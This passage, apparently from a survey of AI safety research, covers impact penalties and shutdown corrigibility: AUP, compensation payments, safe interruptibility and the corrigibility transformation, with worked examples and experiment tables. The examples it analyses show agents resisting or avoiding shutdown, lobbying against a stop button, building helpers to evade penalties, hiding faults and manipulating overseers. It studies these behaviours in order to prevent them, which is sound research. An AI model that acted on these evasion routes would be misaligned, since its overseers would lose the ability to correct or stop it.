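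*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, but none for leaving fragile green patterns alone. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The penalty used a single auxiliary reward and no scale term. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. Finally, the agent trained on the task, for 3.9 million steps in most cases, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

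| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with random new growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three tasks without random growth, but its agents earned less reward. With random growth, they wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, which fits the problems with starting-state comparisons described in the last section.

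AUP does better here partly because it barely penalizes changes that the agent can easily reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, the states' values under any reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this bound is 1 for k = 1 and about 4.7 for k = 5, while an irreversible change can alter the value by up to about 33. The agent can therefore move a crate and put it back later with very little penalty.

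The higher reward on two tasks is harder to explain. A penalty can't raise the best achievable task reward, so it must have helped the agent learn. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty acted as a shaping reward. It can't be potential-based shaping, because the absolute value stops its terms from cancelling, but the survival bonus that helped the walking robots wasn't potential-based either.

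Other results are also unexplained. Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, although adding more had helped on the small grids. A random auxiliary reward that skipped the compression step cut side effects by 48% on the task with random growth but had little effect on the other tasks. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, usually sets of eight, and side effects tended to increase with more levels.

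### Choosing the weight

In SafeLife, agents became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at still higher values they stopped moving. For the small grids, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more consequences of each action and are penalized for them.

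Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ adjust itself while the agent is in use. After each step, someone or something reports a harm ℓ between 0 and 1, and the program updates

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm the designer will accept and η is the step size. With α and η both at 0.1, each fully harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten is harmful. They prove that the average harm is at most α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The proof assumes that a default action is always harmless and that every other action has a penalty above zero, so that a large enough λ always forces the default.

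Their method also allows any scores in place of the Q-values, such as ratings from small language models. The penalty is still the total absolute difference between an action's scores and the default action's scores, so an action that every rater considers safer than the default gets a penalty too.

On a grid where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter, the adjustable version earned a reward of 70, against 62 for fixed-λ AUP, at nearly equal rates of harm (about 22.5% of steps). With a target of 10%, it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% in one text adventure game and from 30% to 8.2% in another, keeping 91% and 76% of the reward. In a test with a coding agent instructed to sabotage some of its work, a panel of weaker models held the rate of accepted sabotage at 5.0%, for a target of 5%, compared with 55% without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29% to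 14.3%, only slightly more than the 12% from always taking the default.

The guarantee requires feedback about actual harm, which AUP was meant to work without. Someone has to recognise a side effect before λ can be adjusted in response. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Making acting look like idling

AUP measures the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures AUP protects are therefore the agent's own options. The paper proposes ruling out unacceptable harm to others first, then letting the agent pursue its objective within that limit. Measuring the agent's own abilities also lets a planning agent lower the penalty without doing less damage.

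Suppose room A has a timer that locks the storeroom after one more step. The one-step version doesn't penalise setting the timer, because the agent could still enter the storeroom on the next step, as it could after idling. Once the timer is running, the agent would lose access to the storeroom even by idling, so leaving the building isn't penalised either, and room A works like room B. The agent's return is 0.81 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.81, or about 3.9, which is higher than the return from either route under the absolute penalty.

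Rollouts fix this case, since the storeroom ends up locked in one simulated future and open in the other. Stuart Armstrong, a safety researcher, described a more general trick in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot has to get a button pressed at the far end of a long corridor. Some squares along the way would give it the power to teleport, which stands for becoming dangerously powerful. The robot gets the auxiliary reward for standing on a second button, which it can reach only by teleporting. Its auxiliary value therefore depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter. If λ is large enough, the robot keeps that distance constant, so it zigzags down the corridor and never gains the power to teleport.

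If the robot can now build a helper from nearby materials, it can do so without a penalty, because it stays two moves from a teleporter throughout and its own auxiliary value doesn't change. It can then idle forever, again without a penalty, while the helper teleports to the first button. This plan is worthwhile whenever it saves enough time over walking.

The trick works because Qᵢ describes what would happen if the agent switched to pursuing Rᵢ, which it never does. For example, the robot could program the helper to dismantle itself if the robot starts to pursue Rᵢ on the next step, and to act without restriction otherwise. Then Qᵢ(s, build) equals Qᵢ(s,∅) for every auxiliary reward, however powerful the helper is. Turner replied that the example implicitly gives the robot new abilities, such as writing arbitrary programs for another machine, but he accepted the argument and called the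 problem the main open challenge for impact penalties. The agents in the small grids could only move, push things and wait, so their results are not evidence about this problem.

### What the repairs cost

A critic of Armstrong's argument replied that simulated futures (rollouts) would contain the helper's effects, so building it would incur a penalty. Armstrong answered in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the agent would still favour building the helper if the penalty were lower than for other useful actions. An intelligent helper can fine-tune the auxiliary values better than any other action could, and once it exists the agent can do nothing without penalty.

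The critic conceded that rollouts can even add a reason to build one. On the winding road from the last section, idling means a crash, so the agent may get a new penalty each time it turns the wheel. If it builds a driver, it can idle from then on and avoid those penalties.

An idle-run comparison measures the agent against a world in which it never acted, so idling after building the helper no longer guarantees a penalty of zero. This detects losses of ability better than gains. An agent that becomes unable to achieve Rᵢ will have a lower value, unless it has a helper that would obey it. But a helper that the agent doesn't control adds nothing to the agent's own value, so the agent can still use one to hide an increase in power. This comparison also brings back the problem of the agent returning the rescued vase to the belt.

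The penalty could include what the helper could achieve, but the program would then have to recognise a helper, which Armstrong suspects is impossible in general. A boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the button does the same job as a simple robot, and it makes little sense to calculate what the boulder could achieve if it had other goals. If the penalty instead covers how well anyone achieves Rᵢ, the agent has a reason to interfere with people who are getting good at it.

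If the auxiliary reward is the task reward itself, the agent could gain power for its task only by raising the value that the penalty tracks. This version of the penalty ignores immediate reward and counts only increases, so that the agent can still do its job. But it no longer penalises breaking a vase that doesn't matter to the task, so most of the protection against ordinary side effects is lost. The agent can also still avoid the penalty by building a helper and programming it to waste exactly as much time as the agent would have lost by idling for a step during construction.

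Setting the timer benefits only an agent that plans ahead to reduce later penalties. Overman and Bayati's method penalizes one choice at a time. The main agent scores a list of possible actions by its own standards, and a separate program subtracts the penalty from each score and picks the action with the highest result. An action gains no advantage from reducing later penalties unless the main agent's scores include that benefit. They might include it if the agent knows how the program chooses and wants its preferred actions chosen later.

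## Compensating an agent for being switched off or given a new goal

Some of the AUP agents left their off-switch alone because the penalty discouraged any large change in what they could achieve. A more direct approach is to compensate an agent for the reward it loses when someone switches it off. This can remove its reason to resist without giving it a reason to seek shutdown, but whether it does depends largely on when the compensation is calculated and from what information.

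### Too little and too much

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person who guards an AI with a detonator and will destroy it at the first sign of defection. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued its own destruction as highly as a successful defection, it would have no reason to take this extra step, which would only add ways for the plan to fail.

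In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study a simple model in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They want a reward that makes the agent shut down after a press but gives it no reason to prevent or cause one. The agent should also build other agents only if they obey the button too. Within these requirements, it should pursue its task.

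Suppose the agent earns 10 from its task if it stays on. The programmers press the button with probability 0.5, and if they do, the agent shuts down and earns a fixed reward c. The agent can interfere to change the probability of a press to 0.1 or 0.9, but it then earns only 9 from the task if it stays on.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
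|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent tries to prevent a press if c is below 7.75 and to cause one if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist whenever the agent can change the probability of a press but does its task less well as a result. The range between the thresholds narrows as interference harms task performance less, until only c = 10 remains.

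They consider too high a reward very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it. Goldstein (2024) considers this problem less serious in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and recommends building AI that wants to shut down. If such an AI found a way to escape human control, it would simply press its own button.

A fixed compensation reward does not stay right for long when an agent is supposed to keep working, because the value of continuing changes as the work proceeds. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) therefore proposes that the program calculate the compensation.

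### The payment and its proof

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general version. An agent has the reward R until someone replaces it with R′. Just after the switch, the agent receives a one-off payment of

C = V⋆(R) − V(R′)

V⋆(R) is the best return the agent could still have expected under R, and V(R′) is the return it now expects under R′. If the agent shuts down and earns nothing more, C equals V⋆(R).

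They prove that the agent acts before the switch as if R would last, and afterwards does what is best for R′. The proof takes two lines:

- After the switch, the agent can no longer change C, so it can only increase its return by earning more of R′.
- Before the switch, the return it expects from that point on is V(R′) + C = V⋆(R), the same as if the switch never happened.

In the button example, the agent's compensation is 10 if it has left the button alone and 9 if it has interfered. Its reward is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button, and interfering only reduces that reward by 1.

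Subtracting V(R′) works like the −Φ(s) in a shaping reward, since the agent loses the value of its later rewards in advance and then receives it as those rewards arrive. Unlike shaping, though, the compensation can change the optimal policy. Designers want this change because, without the compensation, an agent that foresees the switch would try to influence it or would use its time under R to prepare for R′.

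### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate such preparation with a robot at a concert. At the entrance, it decides who gets a wristband that says "18 and over". Half of the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance indicates the right age group two times out of three. The robot can ask for ID, but this reduces its reward by 1. A human checks 1% of visitors, corrects any mistakes and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for each. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without one.

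| Policy at the entrance | Entrance reward per visitor | Bar reward per visitor | Total | Total with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by looks | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 | −1/300 |
| Give everyone a wristband | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 | −1/200 |

Without compensation, the robot nearly doubles its reward by giving everyone a wristband. To prevent this, the designer treats the move from the entrance to the bar as a switch of reward. No entrance reward remains at that point, so V⋆(R) is zero. V(R′) is 1 for a visitor with a wristband and 0 for one without. The compensation is therefore −1 for each wristband, which cancels the reward for the drink. The two policies then differ only in fines, so the robot judges by looks. The 1 is deducted before the robot starts serving at the bar, so it still serves everyone who has a wristband.

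### Rewards that depend on events the agent cannot influence

An alternative is to make the bar reward depend on a different event. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if the agent's policy never affects its probability. The robot can affect whether a visitor has a wristband, but not whether the visitor would have had one if the robot had checked every ID, because only adults would have. If the bar reward depends on this unriggable event, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

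The robot now uses the wristband only as evidence of age. An off-switch that worked this way would have a serious drawback. If an agent's reward depends on whether someone would have pressed the button under some default policy, the agent has no reason to respond when someone actually presses it.

Their other construction avoids this by using the random human checks. The robot earns 1 for serving a checked adult, loses 1 for serving a checked minor, and gets nothing for serving anyone who wasn't checked. It usually doesn't know who was checked, but the wristbands are always right for checked visitors, so it serves people with wristbands and refuses everyone else. Handing out extra wristbands gains nothing, because that changes neither a visitor's age nor the chance of a check.

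This works because an agent ignores cases in which nothing it does affects its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove more generally that if the reward is constant whenever some unriggable event happens, the agent acts as if that event were impossible. The concert robot therefore acts as if a human will check everyone. This method requires a suitable source of chance that the agent can't influence.

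### Going around the button

The compensating reward makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so any small advantage can decide how it treats the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much this can matter with an example in which a person tells an AI system to take either a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows its value. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus.

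A faulty system always prefers the risky action. When θ is 1, its expected reward is 54, but the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the other cases.

Suppose the risky action leads through a "button state", where the system must obey an order to shut down. The person can then always order the safe action, then order shutdown if the system disobeys. This yields 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The table shows what happens when the system can also bypass the button state.

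| Reward for shutting down | Detour | What a faulty system does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Available | Goes around the button | Negative |
| Very large | Available | Shuts down, as does a working system | 0 |
| Compensation | Slightly costly | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Compensation | Slightly profitable | Goes around the button | Negative |

The compensation equals what the system would have expected to earn from the button state onwards, so when θ is 1, the faulty system expects 54 whether or not it shuts down there. The detour yields slightly more or slightly less. Carey notes that the system might gain by avoiding the button and using the button's parts or computing resources for something else.

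This doesn't contradict the theorem. Before the switch, the agent acts as if R would last, and an agent whose reward will never change has no use for a button. Carey also considers a larger payment that includes the profit from the detour, which would make the system exactly indifferent and leave its choice undetermined. The system could defer to the person whenever there is a tie, but compensation creates a tie in every button state, so it would never make its own decisions in those states.

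### A factory with a stop button

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested the payment in a simulated car factory. On each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars for a reward of 2 each or ten electric cars for 1 each. After six steps, the public decides to end petrol production and presses a button, which changes the reward for each petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It plans with a perfect model of the factory and a discount factor of 0.9.

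Without a payment, the agent lobbied for delay at every level of lobbying power above zero. At one level, Holtman also tried changing the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 per car the agent lobbied for delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby. With the calculated payment, the agent didn't lobby at any level tested, and it always built petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars.

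The compensation also made the agent ignore a button press that it could predict perfectly. When it could give up one step of production to build a faster petrol line, it built the line even on the sixth step, just before the press, and never used it. An agent that prepared for the press would run the factory more efficiently, but Holtman accepts the lost efficiency in exchange for safety.

As in Carey's example, a small gain from the button itself was enough to change the agent's behaviour. In one test, pressing or disabling the button changed production in that step by a given percentage. The agent left the button alone when this lowered production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when this raised production by 1%. The payment compensates for the change of reward, but it does not cancel the gain from the extra cars, which were part of the original task reward.

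Holtman therefore suggests making the button hard to tamper with. For example, an operations centre could regularly send the agent a signed message that permits it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. To avoid shutdown, it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This is an engineering measure, not part of the theorem, so how well it works depends on what the agent can do.

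### When to calculate the payment

Soares and colleagues examined compensation based on the agent's last action before the button is pressed. The compensation is the difference between the reward the agent would expect from that action if nobody pressed the button and what it would expect under the new reward if somebody did. They pointed out that an agent could exploit this by placing a bet and building a mechanical arm that presses the button if the bet loses.

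Holtman simulated this in the factory. If the agent wins the gamble, it produces twenty cars instead of the usual ten. If it loses, it produces none and the arm presses the button.

| Chance of winning | No payment | Payment that assumes no press | Payment from the state after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Builds cars | Gambles | Builds cars |
| 0.4 | Builds cars | Gambles | Builds cars |
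| 0.5 | Builds cars | Gambles | Does either |
| 0.6 | Builds cars | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The button goes unpressed only if the agent wins. After a loss, the payment in the third column therefore compensates the agent as if it had won and produced twenty cars, which makes losing as good as winning. The payment in the last column is based on the agent's actual situation, in which it has already lost, so the agent gambles only when the odds are good enough. But the agent still doesn't mind that the arm will press the button, so it fails the requirement not to cause a press.

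Even without the assumption that nobody pressed, the payment can still give the agent a reason to lobby if the calculation starts one step too early. If the agent lobbied on the last step, it also built nine petrol cars, which are worth 18 under the old reward and −18 under the new one, so the payment includes a bonus of 36. Holtman found that an agent with enough lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press to collect such a bonus sooner.

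Assuming that nobody presses the button also causes a problem when the agent is certain that someone will, because the program then has to divide by zero. Armstrong anticipated this in a 2010 paper and suggested making the outcome depend on something like a quantum measurement. For example, a quantum device could block the button's signal once in a million times, and the agent would act as if the signal were going to be blocked. This also solves the problem with the gamble, because whether the signal is blocked is unrelated to whether the agent won.

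### Forecasts that the agent can influence

The payment should be based on the agent's own forecast of what it would earn by continuing. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10, but the designer's more accurate model predicts only 8. With a payment of 8, the agent expects to lose 2 when someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how its environment works, and add that if it doesn't, the program must calculate everything with the agent's model.

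This compensation is safe as long as the forecasts are right on average. Suppose the agent is about to learn whether a project is worth 20 or 0, with equal probability. If it arranges for the button to be pressed only after good news, it gets a payment of 20 after good news and 0 from the project after bad news, for an average of 10. It would get the same average if the button were never pressed.

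But suppose the agent finds a fault that makes the project worthless, and can hide it from the forecasting program. The agent then gets 20 if someone switches it off and nothing if it continues, so it has a reason to hide the fault and to get itself switched off. The same problem arises when the agent makes the forecast itself, if it can erase its own memory of the fault. The corrigibility transformation, covered in the next section, also relies on a forecast of value.

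The other half of the payment can create a similar incentive. Holtman's first design calculates V(R′) for a hypothetical agent in the same factory whose program contains only R′. The real agent's program also contains R and the payment rule, so a sensor could distinguish them, and the real agent can build a device that sabotages electric production if it detects the hypothetical agent. Suppose this lowers the hypothetical agent's earnings from 40 to 10. The payment then subtracts only 10, while the real agent goes on to earn 40. In the simulation, the agent built the device when it had the option and also lobbied for an earlier press.

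In Holtman's improved design, the imagined agent has the same program as the real one, so no device can distinguish them. He couldn't complete a proof without assuming that the environment treats the two agents alike, and he found the problem by asking what an agent could do if this assumption were false.

### Keeping the rule and passing it on

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C from its program. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε)V(R′), for some small ε, so that the agent keeps a slight interest in the new reward. This may make the payment rule more stable, but it brings back some of the incentive to prepare for R′. In the wristband example, giving everyone a wristband adds 1/600 in fines and raises the bar reward by 99/200, so the robot is dishonest again if ε is above 1/297.

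Holtman's payment gives the agent a stronger reason to preserve the new reward. It subtracts what a competent agent would earn under R′, rather than what this agent will earn. An agent that changes its program to pursue something else still loses the full amount but earns less of it back. Holtman proves that if there is any chance of a press, the agent prefers to preserve R′, other things being equal.

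Outside incentives may still lead the agent to delete the payment rule. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars for deleting it. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. When a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward was added, it took an offer of about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent devote excessive resources to protecting its program from very unlikely accidents, and would make it easy to blackmail.

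Keeping the rule is also not enough if the agent can't carry out the new goal. In another simulation, electric production would fail on step 10 unless the agent gave up one car on step 3. The compensated agent didn't give up the car, and later it could build nothing. When it could build a second petrol line, it was indifferent to whether the line would obey a stop signal. Armstrong likewise warned in 2010 that an AI that improves itself might keep its indifference to one event but change its goals in other ways that defeat the purpose.

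Holtman's remedy is to penalize the agent by 10,000 whenever an agent that pursued R′ from the current state could expect to earn less than 5. With this penalty, the agent protected electric production and made the second line stoppable. But the penalty protects only what R′ measures. A second line that made petrol engines instead of whole cars would not lower R′, so the penalty would give the agent no reason to make that line stoppable. Holtman still expects capable agents to prefer helpers they can redirect, because the agents' own plans may change.

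### Learners that need no payment

Some algorithms ignore interruptions when learning, even without compensation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do more valuable work outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it learns to stay inside.

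"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes that an interruption temporarily replace the robot's policy, so that from the robot's point of view it has chosen different actions. The paper calls a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

A policy that is optimal given the interruptions can fail this test. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where someone might. Without interruptions, these options are worth 1.8 and 2. If interruptions are frequent enough to lower the second value to 1.75, the agent avoids the second place, much as Carey's system goes around the button.

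Q-learning avoids this because it updates its estimate for an action using the best next action, even if the agent then does something else. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an operator forces the robot to take one worth 2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning moves its estimate towards 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa, which uses the action the robot actually takes, moves its estimate towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a compensating reward can correct Sarsa's update. Here the reward is 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2, which raises Sarsa's target to 9. For Q-learning, the same formula gives a compensating reward of zero.

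Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to keep trying every action, so interruptions must be random at first and become near-certain only gradually. The operator must also interrupt by changing the agent's actions. If pressing the button ended the run instead, Q-learning would count no reward after the press, and the agent would learn to avoid the button.

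### Preparing for a press without causing one

An agent that plans ahead can prepare for both outcomes if its reward treats the press as something outside its control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a method of this kind, which Taylor proposed in 2016 under the name "causal indifference". The agent maximises

E[ R | do(no request) ] + E[ R′ | do(request) ]

Here "do" means that the agent imagines someone fixing the outcome from outside, whatever the agent has done to influence it. In the factory gamble, an agent that imagines no press in this way can still lose. It has a 30% chance of winning, so it expects gambling to yield 0.3 × 20 = 6 cars. It doesn't gamble, because it would usually make ten.

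The second term gives the agent a reason to remain able to shut down. Suppose R′ subtracts 1 for any helper that keeps running after a request, and building a stoppable helper yields 0.1 less reward than building an unstoppable one. An agent with the ordinary compensation builds the unstoppable helper, because before the switch it maximizes only R. A causally indifferent agent builds the stoppable one despite losing 0.1. For the same reason, it won't dismantle the button for a small reward, provided that "request" refers to the person's decision, not the button's signal.

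The designer must choose each term's weight. The agent gives the same weight to preparing for a request whether the request is almost certain or very unlikely, so it may give up task reward for preparations nobody will need.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* states a narrow version of the problem. An AI should switch from one goal to another when someone operates a switch, and should want to keep the switch working without wanting to cause or prevent its use. Causal indifference comes close to solving this version in a model that exactly defines what counts as operating the switch. Holtman concludes that his design solves the main problems Soares and colleagues left open. However, he relies on physical safeguards to keep the agent from tampering with the button, and on the agent's own interests to make it build helpers that can be stopped.

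### When the person gives the wrong instruction

Carey and Everitt conclude that no existing algorithm meets all the original requirements. They regard an agent as safe to instruct only if it shuts down on request, makes sure the person asks for shutdown whenever that would be better, and keeps shutdown from doing harm. The last condition rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the person well informed.

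In the counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. The agent can earn a small extra reward by manipulating the person, which sometimes stops them from asking for shutdown when they should. Under both methods, the agent gains nothing by changing the request, but it still manipulates the person for the extra reward and then obeys whatever they say. The person's average result is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had always shut down.

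Carey and Everitt propose maximising the task reward only among policies that meet all three of their conditions, and prove that this works if such a policy exists. But checking the conditions requires specifying what is good for the person, and a designer who could do that could use the specification directly as the agent's reward.

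## Paying a forecast of value and looking one step ahead

An agent receives a compensatory reward only when someone switches it off or changes its goal. Two methods from 2025 instead reward the agent at every step, and each reward includes a forecast of how good the current action will prove in the long run. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it maximizes only the current reward and has no incentive to influence the states in which later rewards are calculated. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses this idea to make an agent accept shutdown and changes of goal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to stop an agent from learning plans that earn reward in ways the designer didn't intend.

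### Why the discount has to be zero

In the room with two doors, the optimal Q-values are 5 for the front door, 3 for the side door and 4.5 for staying one more step. Suppose the designer replaces the reward with these Q-values.

| Policy | Paid Q⋆, discount 0.9 | Paid Q⋆, discount zero |
|---|---|---|
| Front door at once | 5 | 5 |
| Side door at once | 3 | 3 |
| Stay forever | 45 | 4.5 |

An agent that still uses a discount factor of 0.9 keeps collecting the forecast of 4.5 and never leaves. With a discount factor of zero, it compares 5, 3 and 4.5 and takes the front door.

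This works in every MDP, because the optimal actions in a state are those with the highest Q⋆(s,a). The forecasts can be off by an amount b(s) that depends only on the state, since this doesn't change how an agent that looks only one step ahead ranks the actions.

By the same argument, looking one step ahead doesn't make an agent safe. If the front door swings into a vase that the reward ignores, the Q-value of using that door is still 5, and the one-step agent breaks the vase just as the far-sighted one did. The agent's foresight now comes entirely from the forecast, so its behaviour depends on what the forecast includes. Hudson leaves out the effect of being switched off, and Farquhar and colleagues leave out whatever a human overseer can't foresee.

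### Building the corrigibility transformation

An agent is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Hudson's example, an agent can do a task worth 10 while a person watches. The person is going to ask it to stop, which would leave it with 0. The agent can also unplug its off-switch first, which subtracts 1, and then finish the task for a total of 9.

Hudson starts by replacing the reward R with Q, the forecast of value, and setting the discount to zero. This alone does not change the optimal policy, since the forecast is 9 for unplugging the switch and 0 for leaving it alone.

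The next change lets the agent refuse any update without losing reward. Each action now includes a choice between refusing (0) and accepting (1). *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a post that presents the same method, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Since the agent can simply refuse, it no longer has a reason to give up 1 unit of reward to unplug the switch.

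The program then pays the agent the value of its action as if it had refused, whatever it chose. This makes the agent indifferent between refusing and accepting. A small bonus δ for accepting breaks the tie, and the complete reward is

R_C(s,aᵢ) = Q(s,a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s,a₀) if i = 0

Here a₀ is the chosen action combined with a refusal. The table uses δ = 0.5.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Paid as if it refused | With the bonus |
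|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, accept | 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

The best action is now to leave the switch alone and stop when asked. Any positive δ gives this result, because the agent can get the bonus whichever way it does the task. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not anyone sends one, so it has no reason to provoke one.

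The agent can know about the switch, foresee the request, and know that it will earn nothing from the task. But its discount factor must be zero, since otherwise it would refuse in order to keep receiving payments on later steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the optimal actions in every state would stay the same even if requests stopped having any effect. This definition covers only requests through channels the designer has approved, so the agent may still resist a thief who tries to reprogram it.

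According to Theorem 1, the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible, meaning one whose reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. The proof is that the forecasts assume the agent refuses, and a refused request changes nothing, so the forecasts are the same whether or not requests work.

The theorem also states that, up to the first request, the transformed agent earns as much of the original reward as an agent that pursues the original goal directly. This part further assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. If people are more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent, the assumption fails, though the agent probably benefits.

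An agent that is corrigible in this sense might still unplug its switch. If unplugging carried no penalty, both ways of accepting would yield 10.5, and the agent could do either. If unplugging also saved electricity worth 0.1, the agent would do it. Neither case violates the definition, because the agent isn't trying to avoid a request. Holtman's factory agent had the same weakness when disabling the button raised production by 1%. Hudson mentions the case without a penalty in a footnote and concludes that designers must ensure that disrupting the channels carries one.

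### Paying before the action takes effect

A compensation payment could let an agent gain by erasing its own memory of a fault that makes a project worthless. Hudson avoids this by having the program make the payment after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. This is possible because the payment doesn't depend on the next state.

Suppose the agent knows about the fault and considers erasing its memory of it. The system that forecasts the value of erasing it still knows about the fault, so the forecast is 0. The next forecast might be 20, but the agent's choice doesn't depend on the next reward. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by rewriting its goal into one that is easier to satisfy.

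Hudson proves that this protection against the agent changing its own goal holds even if the agent has learned a slightly wrong goal, as long as that goal matches the intended one whenever the agent keeps its goal. But the forecaster can also learn to predict the wrong thing. If it predicts the number on a reward counter instead of the work the counter is supposed to measure, it will forecast a high value for tampering with the counter, and the agent will tamper. Hudson argues that training makes some of these mistakes less likely, because the forecaster learns to predict the original goal from an agent that is pursuing a different one. The mistakes are still possible, though.

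### Errors in the agent's own forecasts

In practice, a neural network called a critic has to learn the Q-values from experience. Its errors can't make the agent refuse a request, because the same estimate determines the reward for refusing and for accepting, and the reward for accepting is always δ higher.

But errors in the critic's estimates can make the agent unplug the switch. Suppose the critic estimates that a refusal works only 80% of the time. It then values leaving the switch alone at 8 and unplugging it at 9, so the agent unplugs it. The agent leaves the switch alone only if the estimated success rate of refusals is above 90%. This is why *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* recommends letting some refusals take effect during training. If each refusal takes effect at random, a person who repeats an important request will soon succeed.

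A commenter on the post objected that learning these values requires running an agent that resists correction for many steps, which seems feasible only in a simulation. The reply was that developers could start with a model that already predicts the world well, and that any training outside a simulation has similar difficulties.

The critic may also have an incentive to forecast dishonestly. Suppose one action gives 5 for certain and another gives 0 or 12 with equal probability, for an average of 6. If the critic forecasts honestly, the agent gambles, and the critic's average squared error is 36. If it forecasts 4 for the gamble, the agent takes the certain 5, and the error is zero because the false forecast is never tested. Hudson's remedy is to score two critics against each other, so that an unpredictable outcome adds equally to both critics' errors and neither gains by steering the agent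 away from it.

### Two gridworld tests

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a goal and must cross two tiles on the way. Each tile shuts the agent down with probability 0.9. One sends a proper shutdown request, which the agent can refuse, and the other is an improper interruption. A button next to the route disables each tile. The agent should disable only the improper tile and accept shutdown from the proper one.

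Hudson compared the transformation with a standard agent, agents that received a bonus of 2 or 128 when they shut down on request, and an agent that couldn't refuse. The table shows percentages of 64 training runs, tested with both tiles active.

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 89 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard | 6 | 78 | 11 |
| Bonus of 2 | 6 | 78 | 11 |
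| Bonus of 128 | 9 | 75 | 11 |
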